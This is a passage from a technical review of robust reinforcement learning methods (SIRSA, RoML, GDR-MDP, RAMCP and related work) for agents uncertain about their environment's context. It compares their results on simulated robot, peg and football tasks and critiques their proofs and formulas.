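That depends on the width of the set reflecting what is still unknown, which the method does not guarantee. If the data contain no information about the peg's size, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average size of the pegs that fit the starting set. With perfect training, all four networks would make that same prediction, the width would fall to zero, and the policy would act as if the size were known. Imperfect training leaves some differences between the predictions, but nothing ensures that they reflect the real uncertainty. Xie and colleagues report the size of the prediction errors for the roundabout, but not how often the set contained the true context. Ensembles of 8 or 16 networks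 performed about the same as ensembles of four.

### Results on the peg task

Xie and colleagues trained each policy on 800 contexts drawn from 80 uncertainty sets. For testing, they built 20 new sets around contexts absent from training, ran the policy in 50 contexts drawn from each set, and took the lowest of the 50 returns as the worst case. They repeated the whole procedure for ten training runs per method. Fifty draws give only a rough idea of the true worst case, because there is a 60% chance that none of them comes from the worst 1% of contexts.

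They compared SIRSA with several alternatives. "System identification alone" uses the same inferred set as SIRSA but maximises the average return. EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2016) trains on the worst fraction α of all training environments, so it treats their whole range as one broad uncertainty set. Set-EPOpt is a stronger version that receives the initial set for each episode but does not update it. The policy mixture draws five contexts from the initial set and mixes the policies for them. The last policy in the table receives the true context.

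| Policy | Peg, worst case | Peg, average | Half-cheetah, worst case | Minitaur, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | 43.2 | 75.1 | 2,272 | 172.2 |
| Policy mixture | 45.2 | 92.9 | 3,988 | 178.0 |
| Set-EPOpt | 70.6 | 96.9 | 3,806 | 183.1 |
| System identification alone | 73.7 | 101.3 | 3,774 | 174.0 |
| SIRSA | 83.4 | 109.5 | 4,146 | 187.8 |
| True context given | 78.2 | 122.0 | 4,246 | 172.2 |

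The peg returns exceed 50, the most that the reward as described allows in 50 steps, so they are useful only for comparing policies.

The largest gain came from giving the policy the set of contexts it might face. Set-EPOpt's worst case was 27 points above EPOpt's, and SIRSA added another 13. Training on only the worst runs can also prevent learning. EPOpt scored exactly 0 in both the worst case and the average when it trained on the worst quarter of its data. Xie and colleagues' version of EPOpt picks that quarter by the return of each recorded run, so on a task where most failures earn nothing, it may contain no successful insertion to learn from.

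The worst-case scores of SIRSA and system identification alone are closer, at 83.4 and 73.7, with standard errors of about 4.5 each. SIRSA probably has a real advantage, but its size is uncertain. With α = 1, where SIRSA maximises the average as the other method does, its worst-case score was 73.5, so training on the worst half accounts for the whole difference. Xie and colleagues tried four values of α for each method that has this setting and reported the best, which slightly favours SIRSA over methods without it.

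SIRSA's worst case was at least as good as that of the policy that was given the peg's true size and trained to maximise average return. Not knowing the size did lower SIRSA's average return, which was 109.5, compared with 122.0 for the other policy.

### Running robots, changing contexts and wrong starting sets

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. Its mass and joint friction vary, and one of its joints ignores commands with an unknown probability. SIRSA's worst-case score was 4,146, close to the 4,246 of the policy given the true context and far above EPOpt's 2,272. But SIRSA did best with α = 1, so caution did not contribute to this result. It scored about the same with α = 0.5 (4,126) but only 3,583 with α = 0.75. System identification alone averaged 3,774, but its training runs varied a great deal (standard error 318), so its gap to SIRSA may be due to chance.

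When the initial set covered the full range of contexts, SIRSA's average return was 4,281. Set-EPOpt scored 3,360 and EPOpt 1,516, even though EPOpt had trained for exactly this range.

Another test replaced the half-cheetah's context with a new one every 50 steps within an episode. Benad and colleagues' tests of reversed actuators did not include such changes. SIRSA scored 4,913, the policy mixture 4,698 and system identification alone 4,277. The policy given the true context scored 4,580, so knowing each new context exactly was not enough to get the highest score. However, all the new contexts came from the initial set, so a policy suited to the whole set was also suited to every change. A load far outside the set would be a harder test.

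Xie and colleagues also gave the policies initial sets that excluded the true context, which lay between 1.25 and 2 set widths from the centre in every parameter. The returns of Set-EPOpt and the policy mixture fell fastest as the distance grew. SIRSA and system identification alone lost less, because their networks can predict a context outside the initial set if the data support it. This correction works only when the context affects the data. If the initial set wrongly describes a large peg as small, the arm gets no data that could correct the error before it chooses a box.

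On the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with varying mass and one unreliable leg, all the methods performed about equally well. Even EPOpt scored as high as the policy given the true context. By the definition, the Minitaur's contexts are barely critical, because one way of walking suits them all and an error in the estimate does little harm.

### Preparing for hard tasks

SIRSA guards against contexts that the agent cannot rule out when it acts. But some contexts are hard even when the agent has identified them with certainty. For example, a robot carrying its heaviest load may still fall because it trained too little with that load. Greenberg and colleagues, who call contexts "tasks", address this with RoML (Robust Meta RL), which changes the tasks that a policy trains on.

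In the invented peg example, a policy that always picks the near box scores 0 with large pegs, so RoML would sample large pegs more often. Once they made up half of the training episodes, picking the near box would return 15 on average and picking the far box 20, so the policy would learn to pick the far box, as SIRSA does. If a camera measures the peg, the methods differ. SIRSA's uncertainty set should shrink to a single size, removing the need for caution. RoML would still train more on large pegs, because they yield lower returns than small ones even when their size is known.

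RoML builds on a simpler method, CVaR-ML, which runs a batch of tasks, ranks them by return and trains only on the lowest fraction α. Researchers had long used the same approach in ordinary reinforcement learning, ranking individual runs, or trajectories, instead of tasks. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a technical flaw in that version does not arise when the method ranks tasks.

The flaw concerns the baseline. A policy-gradient method makes each run more or less likely in proportion to its return minus a baseline *b*. Modern methods use a critic's prediction as the baseline to reduce noise. When the method learns from all runs, the baseline doesn't affect the average update, because the probabilities of all runs add up to 1 and a push in the same direction on every run cancels out.

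If the method learns only from the worst runs, the push no longer cancels. Suppose five equally likely runs return 10, 8, 6, 2 and −6, and α = 0.4, so that the method learns only from the last two. If the critic predicted −10 for both, they look better than expected, by 12 and 4 points. The update makes both of them more likely, at the expense of the three good runs that it leaves out. The only baseline that avoids this bias is the border *q* between the worst fraction and the rest:

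$$\nabla J = \int_{-\infty}^{q} (x-q)\,\nabla P(x)\,dx,$$

where *x* is the return and *P* its probability density (a constant factor 1/α is left out here and below). With *q* = 2, the two runs count as 0 and −8, and the update correctly discourages the worst one. But a method that must use *q* as its baseline cannot use a critic to reduce noise.

With tasks, the worst fraction is a set Ω of tasks *z*, and the policy has no influence on how often each of them occurs. It influences only the returns within them, and the method learns from all the runs in each task, good and bad. Within a task the probabilities again add up to 1, so any baseline that does not itself depend on the policy's parameters is harmless:

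$$\nabla J = \int_{\Omega} D(z)\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}(x-b)\,\nabla P_z(x)\,dx\,dz,$$

where *D(z)* is the probability density of the task. The set Ω does change as the policy learns. But the tasks that enter or leave it are on the border, where they all have the same average return, and the total probability of the set stays at α, so the exchange adds nothing to the gradient.

The proof assumes that the method ranks tasks by their true average returns, which rules out selection by luck. In the experiments, however, CVaR-ML ran each task only once per batch, so an unlucky run could put an easy task among the hard ones.

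RoML avoids CVaR-ML's waste of data by using the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for sampling rare events, to draw hard tasks more often. After each batch, it shifts the sampling distribution towards roughly the fifth of the tasks with the lowest returns, using weights that correct for having already drawn some tasks too often. To avoid narrowing to the single worst task, it compares returns with those of the worst fraction α of tasks under the original distribution. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from that fraction would cut the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its former value, or a twentieth for α = 0.05.

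### What RoML achieved

The paper's first test resembles the peg task. An agent must reach a goal by crossing a short bridge over an abyss or taking a longer, safe path. Rain makes the bridge slippery, but this affects the agent only once it is on the bridge. The weather stays the same for all four episodes of a task, so crossing in the first episode gives the agent information it can use in the other three. VariBAD, a standard method that maximises average return, learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. CVaR-ML and RoML learned to take the longer path. RoML learned much faster than CVaR-ML, and its average return was competitive with VariBAD's.

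Greenberg and colleagues then used simulated robots that varied in their goals, mass, body shape or up to ten physical properties at once. They trained each method 30 times and measured its average return over the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks. They added RoML to VariBAD in twelve environments and to another method, PEARL, in six. The worst-5% return rose in all 18 comparisons, and the average over all tasks also rose in five. The improvements varied widely. RoML raised VariBAD's score from 1,072 to 1,259 for the half-cheetah with varying mass, but only from 1,365 to 1,368 for a four-legged robot with varying body shape. With the extra practice, a heavy humanoid learned to lean forward so that gravity pulled it along.

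CVaR-ML failed to learn in every half-cheetah environment, scoring 38 while VariBAD scored 1,072. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that discarding most of each batch left it too little data to learn from. CVaR-ML's noisy ranking of tasks may also have contributed.

To use RoML, a designer must be able to choose the training tasks and must know how they are distributed. The designer also chooses the family of sampling distributions, and a distribution with only one peak cannot concentrate on very light and very heavy loads at the same time.

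Later work tries to find hard tasks without running them all. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) introduced MPTS, which trains a network to predict how badly the policy will do on a task, so that it can pick the hardest from a large pool of candidates. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, found that when the pool was eight times the size of the training batch, MPTS picked tasks from a narrow range, and the performance of a simulated walker collapsed. Their own method, PDTS, also rewards variety among the chosen tasks. Built on PEARL, PDTS scored 1,296 over the worst 5% of tasks on the half-cheetah with varying mass, against 1,209 for MPTS and 1,197 for RoML. With varying body shape, the scores were 993, 945 and 855.

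Predictions of difficulty also go out of date, because each update changes the policy and a task that was harder than another before the update may be easier after it. The method in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* predicts how difficult tasks will be after the coming update instead of before it. Over the worst 10% of tasks for the simulated walker, it returned −1.5, against −27.9 for MPTS, and it took only 8% longer to train than a method that draws tasks at random. Selecting hard tasks can also make a policy worse at them if it practises on too few others. In the same paper, training only on the tasks that scored worst, as CVaR-ML does, returned 96.8 over the worst 10% of tasks on a lunar lander with varying engine strength, against 185.5 for ordinary training for average return.

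### Uncertainty that the agent could reduce

None of these training methods can reveal the peg's size. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) applies the CVaR objective to the identification model itself, so that training concentrates on the systems where the model's error is greatest. That can reduce errors caused by poor training, but the model still cannot identify a context that has no effect on the data.

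An agent can sometimes collect the missing data by acting differently. SIRSA gives it no incentive to do so, and Xie and colleagues' experiments hardly test this, because they designed their parameters to be either identifiable within one step or impossible to identify in time. They leave contexts that a planned sequence of actions would reveal to future work.

Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, using the example of an object with unknown mass and damping (resistance that grows with speed). If a robot pushes the object around quickly and abruptly, a heavier object with less damping moves almost exactly like a lighter one with more. Pushing harder produces more data about both quantities but doesn't separate them. The remedy is to alternate between movements dominated by acceleration,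 which reveal the mass, and movements dominated by speed, which reveal the damping.

Their method measures how much of the information about one parameter remains after accounting for the others. If the effects of two parameters on the motion have a correlation of ρ, the remaining share is 1 − ρ², which is 19% at ρ = 0.9 and only 2% at ρ = 0.99. The method searches for a sequence of movements in which every parameter has a large remaining share at some point. In simulations of a simple linear system, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a small drone, it reduced identification error by an average of 39.6% compared with the best earlier exploration method.

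A robot may not need to know every parameter. Shin and colleagues say their method in *Learning What Matters* (2026) concentrates on the parameters relevant to the task, which is similar to looking for critical contexts. Their simulated robots have between 31 and 119 physical parameters each, so ignoring those that don't matter could save much exploration. Both methods suit an arm that can test a peg before the episode starts, but they are less useful to an arm that has 50 steps and a single attempt.

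*Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) addresses both exploration and the unreliable width of the uncertainty set. Its method plans with equations of motion instead of using a learned policy. It starts from a set that contains the true parameters and removes only values that the measurements rule out, given a known limit on disturbances. If a movement reveals nothing about a parameter, the set does not shrink in that direction. Before acting, the planner also calculates how much information a planned movement is guaranteed to provide, and can favour informative movements. The method ran in real time on a small drone, learning during flight how strongly the motors responded. The guarantee depends on the equations and the disturbance limit being right, whereas SIRSA needs neither.

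SIRSA needs the true context of every training environment. A simulator provides it, but records of real patients or customers usually do not. Xie and colleagues suggest learning a substitute from the data. They did not test SIRSA against an attacker. False readings that consistently match the wrong context could make the four networks agree on it. The uncertainty set would then narrow around that context, and the policy would stop being cautious even though its estimate was wrong.

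## Football teams of unknown type: guarding against errors in the belief

Xu and colleagues build their uncertainty set around a belief, whereas SIRSA builds its set around a point estimate of the peg. One of their tests is a simulated football attack in which three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, and the agent doesn't know which types of player are on the pitch. The agent controls one attacker at a time, and a pass switches control to another player. The simulator's own program controls the other players.

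In half of the episodes, the attackers are central midfielders, who tend to run into the penalty area, and the defender is a centre back, who guards the middle, so a good plan is to pass to the wing and shoot from there. In the other half, the types are swapped. The defending midfielder guards the wing, so the player with the ball should run straight into the penalty area and shoot. To sharpen the contrast, Xu and colleagues add random errors to the agent's actions when it uses the wrong plan under heavy pressure from the defence.

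The players' skill varies too. On a scale where the best player has 1.0, either the attackers have 1.0 and the defenders 0.7, or the attackers have 0.9 and the defenders 0.6. Skill affects how often a plan succeeds, but the right plan depends on the player types. Xu and colleagues' method, the Group Distributionally Robust MDP (GDR-MDP), relies on this difference and guards against errors about the types but not about the skill.

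### Groups of tasks

Xu and colleagues call each context a task and sort the tasks into groups. In their model, the hierarchical latent MDP, the environment starts each episode by drawing a group *z*, then a task *m* from that group with probability μ_z(*m*). Football has two groups, one for each line-up, and each group has two equally likely tasks, one for each level of skill.

The agent keeps a belief *b*(*z*) over the groups. It starts with equal probabilities and updates them with Bayes' rule. Within a group it always uses the fixed weights μ_z(*m*), so the probability of a task is

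$$b(m) = \sum_z \mu_z(m)\,b(z).$$

This is a simplification, because watching the players could also reveal how skilled they are. A policy that used this information might do better than one that is given only the state and the group belief.

Since the belief may be wrong, the policy maximises its expected return under the worst beliefs close to its own:

$$V^* = \max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat b_{0:T}\,\in\,\mathcal C}\;\mathbb E_{\hat b_{0:T}(z)}\,\mathbb E_{\mu_z(m)}\,\mathbb E^{\pi}_m\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

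Here $\hat b_{0:T}$ is a sequence of beliefs, one for each step, and $\mathcal C$ is the uncertainty set. At each step, the set contains every belief that gives each group a probability within ξ of the agent's own estimate. With ξ = 0 the agent trusts its belief completely, and with ξ = 1 it prepares for the worst group regardless of the evidence.

Between these extremes, the set moves with the belief. For example, the self-driving car that waits for an aggressive driver to pass might give "aggressive" a probability of 0.5. With ξ = 0.2, it prepares for a probability as high as 0.7. If the other driver then slows down and the car's estimate falls to 0.02, the car prepares for only 0.22, which may be low enough for it to pull out.

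### What independent errors buy

If an adversary could plan the whole sequence of wrong beliefs together, nobody could compute the best policy in reasonable time. Xu and colleagues therefore assume b-rectangularity, which means that each belief has its own uncertainty set and the worst choice at one step places no limits on the choice at another. The problem then splits into single steps, linked by a Bellman equation:

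$$V(b,s) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\hat b\in\mathcal C_b}\sum_z \hat b(z)\sum_m \mu_z(m)\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[R_m(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_m(s'\mid s,a)\,V(b',s')\right].$$

*R_m* and *P_m* are the rewards and transition probabilities of task *m*, and *b′* is the agent's next belief. The equation gives the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it, so a computer can start with any guess for *V* and improve it step by step. Xu and colleagues prove that this converges to a single answer. If two guesses differ by at most 10 and γ = 0.99, they differ by at most 9.9 after one round and about 9.8 after two, and the difference keeps shrinking toward zero.

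The assumption makes the policy more cautious than it needs to be, because the adversary can make it appear that midfielders are attacking at one step and centre backs at the next, although the players never change during an episode. Guarding against such contradictory errors gives up some return without any benefit.

The equation also treats errors as temporary. It computes the next belief *b′* from the agent's own belief *b*, not from the worst belief, so the adversary's choice at one step doesn't affect the next. With real data, a misleading observation enters the product of likelihoods and keeps distorting the belief until other observations outweigh it. The uncertainty set at each step must therefore be wide enough to cover all the error accumulated so far.

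### A bandit in which the choice flips

Xu and colleagues use a bandit, a decision problem with actions and rewards but no states, to show why they perturb the belief over groups instead of the belief over tasks. Action A gives a reward of 22 in task 0 and 0 in task 1, while action B gives 5 in both. Group 0 contains task 0 with probability 0.8 and task 1 with probability 0.2. Group 1 always contains task 1. The agent assigns each group a probability of 0.5, and ξ = 0.2.

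Task 0 then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so A returns 0.4 × 22 = 8.8 on average. An agent that trusts its belief chooses A.

If an adversary can change the task belief by up to 0.2, it lowers the probability of task 0 from 0.4 to 0.2. A then has an expected return of 0.2 × 22 = 4.4, which is less than 5, so the agent chooses B. If the adversary can change only the group belief, it lowers the probability of group 0 from 0.5 to 0.3. Task 0 then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and A has an expected return of 0.24 × 22 = 5.28, so the agent chooses A.

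| What the agent guards against | Lowest probability of task 0 | Worst-case return of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 8.80 | A |
| Group belief wrong by up to 0.2 (GDR) | 0.24 | 5.28 | A |
| Task belief wrong by up to 0.2 (DR) | 0.20 | 4.40 | B |
| The worst group | 0 | 0 | B |
| The worst task | 0 | 0 | B |

Choosing at random between the actions doesn't help. If the agent picks A with probability *p*, its worst-case return is 5 − 0.6*p* when the task belief may be wrong and 5 + 0.28*p* when the group belief may be wrong, so the best *p* is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Against the worst group, the return is 5(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0. The paper's appendix gives this return as 5*p*, which would make A the better choice, but its conclusion that the agent should choose B is correct.

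Xu and colleagues also prove that, for any policy, the worst-case return under GDR is at least as high as under each of the other three ways of guarding in the table. They conclude that GDR produces less conservative policies, but the theorem does not prove that a GDR policy earns more than the others in the same environment. Each worst-case return is calculated against a different adversary, and a policy's return against a weaker adversary is always at least as high.

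### How much comes from guarding against less

In the bandit, grouping the tasks has the same effect as choosing a smaller ξ. Changing the group belief by up to 0.2 lets the probability of task 0 range from 0.24 to 0.56, while changing the task belief by up to 0.2 lets it range from 0.2 to 0.6. If the designer reduces the limit on the task belief to 0.16, the range is the same as for the group belief, A's worst case is again 5.28, and the agent chooses A.

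Xu and colleagues can reply that the smaller range is the right one if the agent can be wrong only in its group belief. No error in that belief within the limit can lower the probability of task 0 to 0.2, so guarding against 0.2 is unnecessary. This argument requires the weights within each group to be right. If task 0 has probability 0.75 within group 0 instead of 0.8, A's worst case falls to 0.3 × 0.75 × 22 = 4.95 and B becomes the safer choice. GDR-MDP does not protect against that error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) protects against both kinds of error in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Its uncertainty set lets both the share of each group and the data within each group shift.

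The gap between the two adversaries grows with the number of tasks in a group, because Xu and colleagues apply the limit ξ to each probability separately. Suppose the football agent is certain of the line-up, and the two tasks in that group have a probability of 0.5 each. With ξ = 0.2, an adversary that changes the group belief can move a probability of 0.2 to the wrong line-up, while one that changes the task belief can take 0.2 from each task and move 0.4. With three equally likely tasks in a group, the second adversary can move 0.6, which makes the wrong group more likely than the right one.

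Xu and colleagues call their measure the total variation distance, but that distance limits the total probability moved, which would give both adversaries the same 0.2 in these examples. Their proof instead applies the limit to each task separately. With a per-task limit, the theorem can fail when several groups share a task. Suppose two of four equally likely groups always contain task 0. Lowering the probability of each by 0.1 takes 0.2 from task 0, twice as much as an adversary with ξ = 0.1 could take from it directly. This problem does not arise in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because each task belongs to only one group.

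### Finding the worst belief in training

An exact search over beliefs at every training step would be slow, so Xu and colleagues adapt the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of attacking neural networks. The network that predicts the return takes the belief as an input, and its gradient shows which small changes in the belief would lower the prediction. The search picks one group at random, moves the probability of every other group a small step in the harmful direction, and adjusts the chosen group so that the probabilities still add up to one. It repeats this up to 10 times with steps of 0.1 in football, and up to 50 times with steps of 0.02 in the other tests. (The formula in the paper adds the step where it should subtract it, which would find a better belief instead of a worse one.)

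The search may miss the worst belief, but finding a bad one is enough. In the published version of the paper, Xu and colleagues say that any other attack could in principle replace the search. Training starts with a short phase in which the agent receives the true group, because the gradient of an untrained network provides little useful information.

Three learning algorithms use the worst belief in slightly different ways. GDR-DQN is a version of Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the return of each action. The training target is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, and GDR-DQN calculates that value with the worst belief near the agent's own. If the reward is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.95, and the next state is worth 10 with the agent's belief but 7 with the worst one, the target is 7.65 instead of 10.5. GDR-SAC, an actor-critic method, makes the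 same change when it trains its critic.

The algorithms do not quite implement the Bellman equation above. In that equation, a wrong belief changes the probability of each outcome, but the policy still receives its own belief. In the algorithms, the wrong belief is an input to the network that predicts the return. The convergence proof therefore would not cover them even without the usual approximations in training a network.

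GDR-PPO modifies PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic's predicted return as its baseline. The usual advantage is the return minus this baseline. GDR-PPO also subtracts the amount the critic's prediction falls when the agent's belief is replaced by the worst nearby belief. Suppose a run returns 5, and the critic predicts 4 with the agent's belief but 2.5 with the worst nearby one. The usual advantage is 1, but subtracting the drop of 1.5 gives −0.5, so training makes the action less likely.

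In this formula, the drop depends on the state and the belief but not on the action, so GDR-PPO subtracts the same amount whatever the agent does. Like the baseline in RoML's proof, such a term does not change the average update of a plain policy-gradient method. It may still have some effect in practice because PPO limits the size of its updates. But as printed, the term does not systematically favor actions that are safe under a wrong belief.

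### Football, a lunar lander and a half-cheetah

Xu and colleagues tested GDR-PPO on football and the other two algorithms on simulated machines. GDR-DQN controlled a lunar lander whose left and right engines were swapped in half of the episodes, with an engine power of 3 or 6. The swap is the actuator inversion that Benad and colleagues study. GDR-SAC controlled a half-cheetah in which one of six joints did not respond to commands and the torso had 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 times its normal mass. Tasks with the same failed joint formed a group, which gave six groups of three tasks. The limit ξ was 0.4 for the lander and 0.2 for football and the half-cheetah.

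They compared GDR with five alternatives:

| Policy | Information received in training | What it trains for |
|---|---|---|
| No-Belief | state only | average return |
| G-Exact | state and true group | average return |
| G-Belief | state and group belief | average return |
| State-R | state and group belief | errors in the state |
| DR | state and task belief | errors in the task belief |
| GDR | state and group belief | errors in the group belief |

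During training, No-Belief did worse than G-Exact in all three environments, so knowing the group helps. GDR ended with a higher average return than DR and State-R in all three. State-R failed to learn in any of them, and DR's training was very unstable on the lander and the half-cheetah. GDR did about as well on the lander as the policies that train for average return. In football it did slightly worse than G-Exact and better than G-Belief. It beat G-Exact on the half-cheetah, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the altered beliefs may have helped it escape from a poor solution.

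The best policy from each training run was then tested with increasingly unreliable beliefs, which G-Exact now received as well. GDR was the most robust method throughout in football and on the half-cheetah. The result was weaker on the lander, where GDR's mean return was higher than G-Exact's under heavy noise and higher than DR's under light noise, but crashes carry a large penalty and the results varied widely. Every result is an average of only five training runs.

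G-Belief trained with noisy beliefs but was hardly more robust than G-Exact, so training with noise was not enough to make a policy robust. This supports the idea that training against the worst nearby belief made the difference, at least on the half-cheetah. In football, the cause of the gain is less certain because of the problem with GDR-PPO's formula.

### The size of the set

On the half-cheetah, raising ξ to 0.2 improved robustness, but values of 0.25 and above often made training unstable and the policy less robust. Xu and colleagues did not repeat this test in the other environments. The lander trained with ξ = 0.4, so 0.2 is not a general limit.

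Xu and colleagues also trained DR on the half-cheetah with eight values of ξ between 0.01 and 0.35, and it collapsed at all of them except 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.2, it collapsed even after 900,000 episodes of initial training with the true group. They take this as evidence that grouping makes training more stable.

The difference may come largely from how the two methods measure ξ. Each half-cheetah group has three tasks, so if the limit applies to each task separately, DR's adversary can move up to 3ξ of probability from the right group to the wrong ones (0.15 at ξ = 0.05 and 0.3 at ξ = 0.1). GDR's adversary can move only ξ. Measured by total probability moved, DR coped with 0.15 and collapsed at 0.3, while GDR coped with 0.2 and became unstable at 0.25, so the two methods would tolerate about the same amount. Xu and colleagues also report that GDR was more robust to belief noise than DR across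 the different sizes, which is some evidence that grouping itself helps. A fair test would let both adversaries move the same total probability.

### Random noise is not an attack

In these experiments, a program generates the beliefs rather than inferring them from observations of the players or the machine. At every step, it draws a group label, which is correct with a fixed probability and otherwise random. It gives that group a high likelihood and divides the rest equally among the other groups. The robustness tests make the labels less reliable by adding a second probability that a random group replaces the true one.

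This lets Xu and colleagues control the amount of noise precisely, but it leaves out much of what makes inference hard. The evidence is equally good whatever the agent does, so every context can be identified and the agent never has to explore. All pairs of groups are also equally hard to tell apart, whereas two neighbouring failed joints might be harder to distinguish than other pairs.

The noise is also random and favours no particular wrong group, so over many steps the correct labels tend to outweigh the false ones. GDR's return dropped sharply only at noise levels where the belief stayed wrong for a large part of the episode. An attacker would choose the wrong labels deliberately. Three false labels in a row can make the agent almost certain of the wrong group, just as three sags were enough to settle the robot's estimate of its load. The true group is then far outside a set with ξ =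 0.2, and GDR-MDP offers no guarantee. The adversary in training does choose its errors to do harm, but it stays within ξ and starts afresh at every step. Xu and colleagues did not test their policies against an attacker who corrupts the evidence itself, such as the learned adversary in the section on falsified sensor readings.

### RAMCP: planning with a wrong prior

*Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier method that guards against a different error in the belief, a wrong prior. The agent starts with a probability for each of several models of the world, which might come from past patients or a doctor's judgement. Bayes' rule would eventually correct most wrong priors, but a short episode may end before that happens.

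Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP) treats planning as a game. An adversary changes the prior within limits, chance draws a model from the changed prior, and the agent learns as it acts in that model. The limits come from conditional value at risk (CVaR), which lets the adversary multiply the probability of any model by at most 1/α. It can double a probability when α = 0.5 and can't change the prior at all when α = 1.

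Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit that allows two pulls. The prior gives model 1 a probability of 0.6 and model 2 a probability of 0.4. Action 1 pays −0.1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, so it earns nothing but reveals which model is true. Action 2 also reveals the model, but pays 0.5 in model 1 and −0.5 in model 2. Once the agent knows the model, it can choose an action that returns 0.6 on average. The results for the two pulls follow from these numbers:

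| First pull | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Action 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Action 1 ten times in eleven, otherwise action 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

An agent that trusts the prior starts with action 2. With α = 0.5, the adversary can raise the probability of model 2 from 0.4 to 0.8, which lowers the average return of starting with action 2 to 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.30. The best plan is then the mixture in the last row, which returns about 0.55 whatever the prior. Compared with starting with action 2, the mixture returns 0.15 less on average if the prior is right and 0.45 more if model 2 is true. The agent should switch to the mixture when α is below about 0.73, because the adversary can then lower the probability of model 1 below 5/11, where starting with action 1 becomes better.

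Both plans begin with a pull that reveals the model, and they differ only in how much the agent risks on that pull. An agent that prepared for the worst model without learning from the first pull would miss the gain on the second. Sharma and colleagues criticize ordinary robust planning on this point because it ignores that the agent can reduce its uncertainty by acting.

RAMCP finds such plans by having the agent and the adversary respond to each other repeatedly. The agent improves its plan against the average of the adversary's past choices, and the adversary solves a small linear programme to find which allowed prior is worst for the agent, given the agent's average results. Their individual choices can oscillate, but the averages converge. Sharma and colleagues prove that the RAMCP-F version converges to an optimal plan. A faster version, RAMCP-I, has no such proof but gave almost the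 same results on the bandit.

They also tested RAMCP-I on a simulated patient whose health runs from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3. The patient may respond to the three treatments in any of 15 ways. The prior gives one of these a probability of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.054. With α = 1, the plan did best when the prior was right, but its return could fall quickly as the true distribution moved away from the prior. With α = 0.2, the return was lower under the prior but less sensitive to errors in it. With α = 0.6, the return under the prior was only slightly lower than with α = 1, and the plan was still more robust. Rescaling the rewards to penalise bad outcomes, a common shortcut, did worse under every distribution they tried.

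RAMCP's assumptions are in some ways sounder than GDR-MDP's. Its adversary changes the prior once and Bayes' rule then runs normally, so an error persists as it would in reality and the adversary cannot make inconsistent changes from step to step. However, RAMCP requires computation while the agent is acting, which Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid. It simulates every possible sequence of actions up to its planning horizon. The patient test used three treatments and four steps, which gives 81 sequences, but football's 19 actions would give 130,321 over the same number of steps. RAMCP also needs a finite list of models. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) adds that the uncertainty must have a specific parametric form, so RAMCP doesn't suit environments that no such form describes.

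### Later work: one model for the whole episode

Recent research has returned to adversaries that must be consistent. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. Its example is protecting an endangered bird species when experts disagree about how the population behaves. Each expert supplies a model, and the aim is to find a single policy whose return under the worst of these models is as high as possible. The true model stays the same throughout, so the policy doesn't have to guard against the contradictory sequences that rectangular sets allow.

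Bovy and colleagues prove that choosing the worst model is equivalent to choosing the worst initial belief. They can therefore use standard POMDP software to produce a set of plans, then a linear programme to find the mixture of plans with the best worst case, like the ten-to-one mixture in the bandit above. Unlike RAMCP and GDR-MDP, their algorithm lets the adversary choose any initial belief over the models, so the policy does not account for one expert being far more likely to be right than another.

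The tests used the bird problem and RockSample, a standard planning problem in which an agent on a grid must find out which rocks are good. In RockSample, the robust policy's return was close to what the agent could get if it knew the model, and far above the worst return of a policy built for the wrong model. But computation time rose steeply with the number of models. On a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock, robust planning took 2 times as long as solving all the models separately when there were two rocks, 18 times with three, and 65 times with four. The largest RockSample problems had 99 states, so football is far too large a problem for this method.

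Deep learning may help with larger problems. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also judges a policy by its worst result over a finite family of models. Its policies are finite-memory controllers, so formal verification can calculate their worst case efficiently. Xu and colleagues' neural networks cannot be checked this way, so the evidence for their robustness comes only from tests at particular noise levels.

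## A four-legged robot outside its training conditions: detecting that the estimate cannot be trusted

The football agent can misidentify the line-up it faces, but it has trained against both. A walking robot can meet a context that never occurred in its training, such as a load three times heavier than any it has carried, or a floor made of foam. The encoder still outputs a vector, and the policy still acts on it. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that detects when this vector is unreliable and makes the robot walk more cautiously. The paper tests it on the Unitree Go2, the same model of robot that Ren and colleagues simulated on a narrow beam.

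### Teacher and student

GRAM builds on teacher-student training, the two-stage method behind Kumar and colleagues' encoder. The teacher is the policy that receives the true context $c_t$ in simulation, compressed into a vector $z_t = f(c_t)$. The network *f* learns together with the policy, so the vector keeps whatever helps to earn reward. The student is the same policy acting on the output of the encoder φ, which learns to match the teacher's vector from the recent history $h_t$ by minimising

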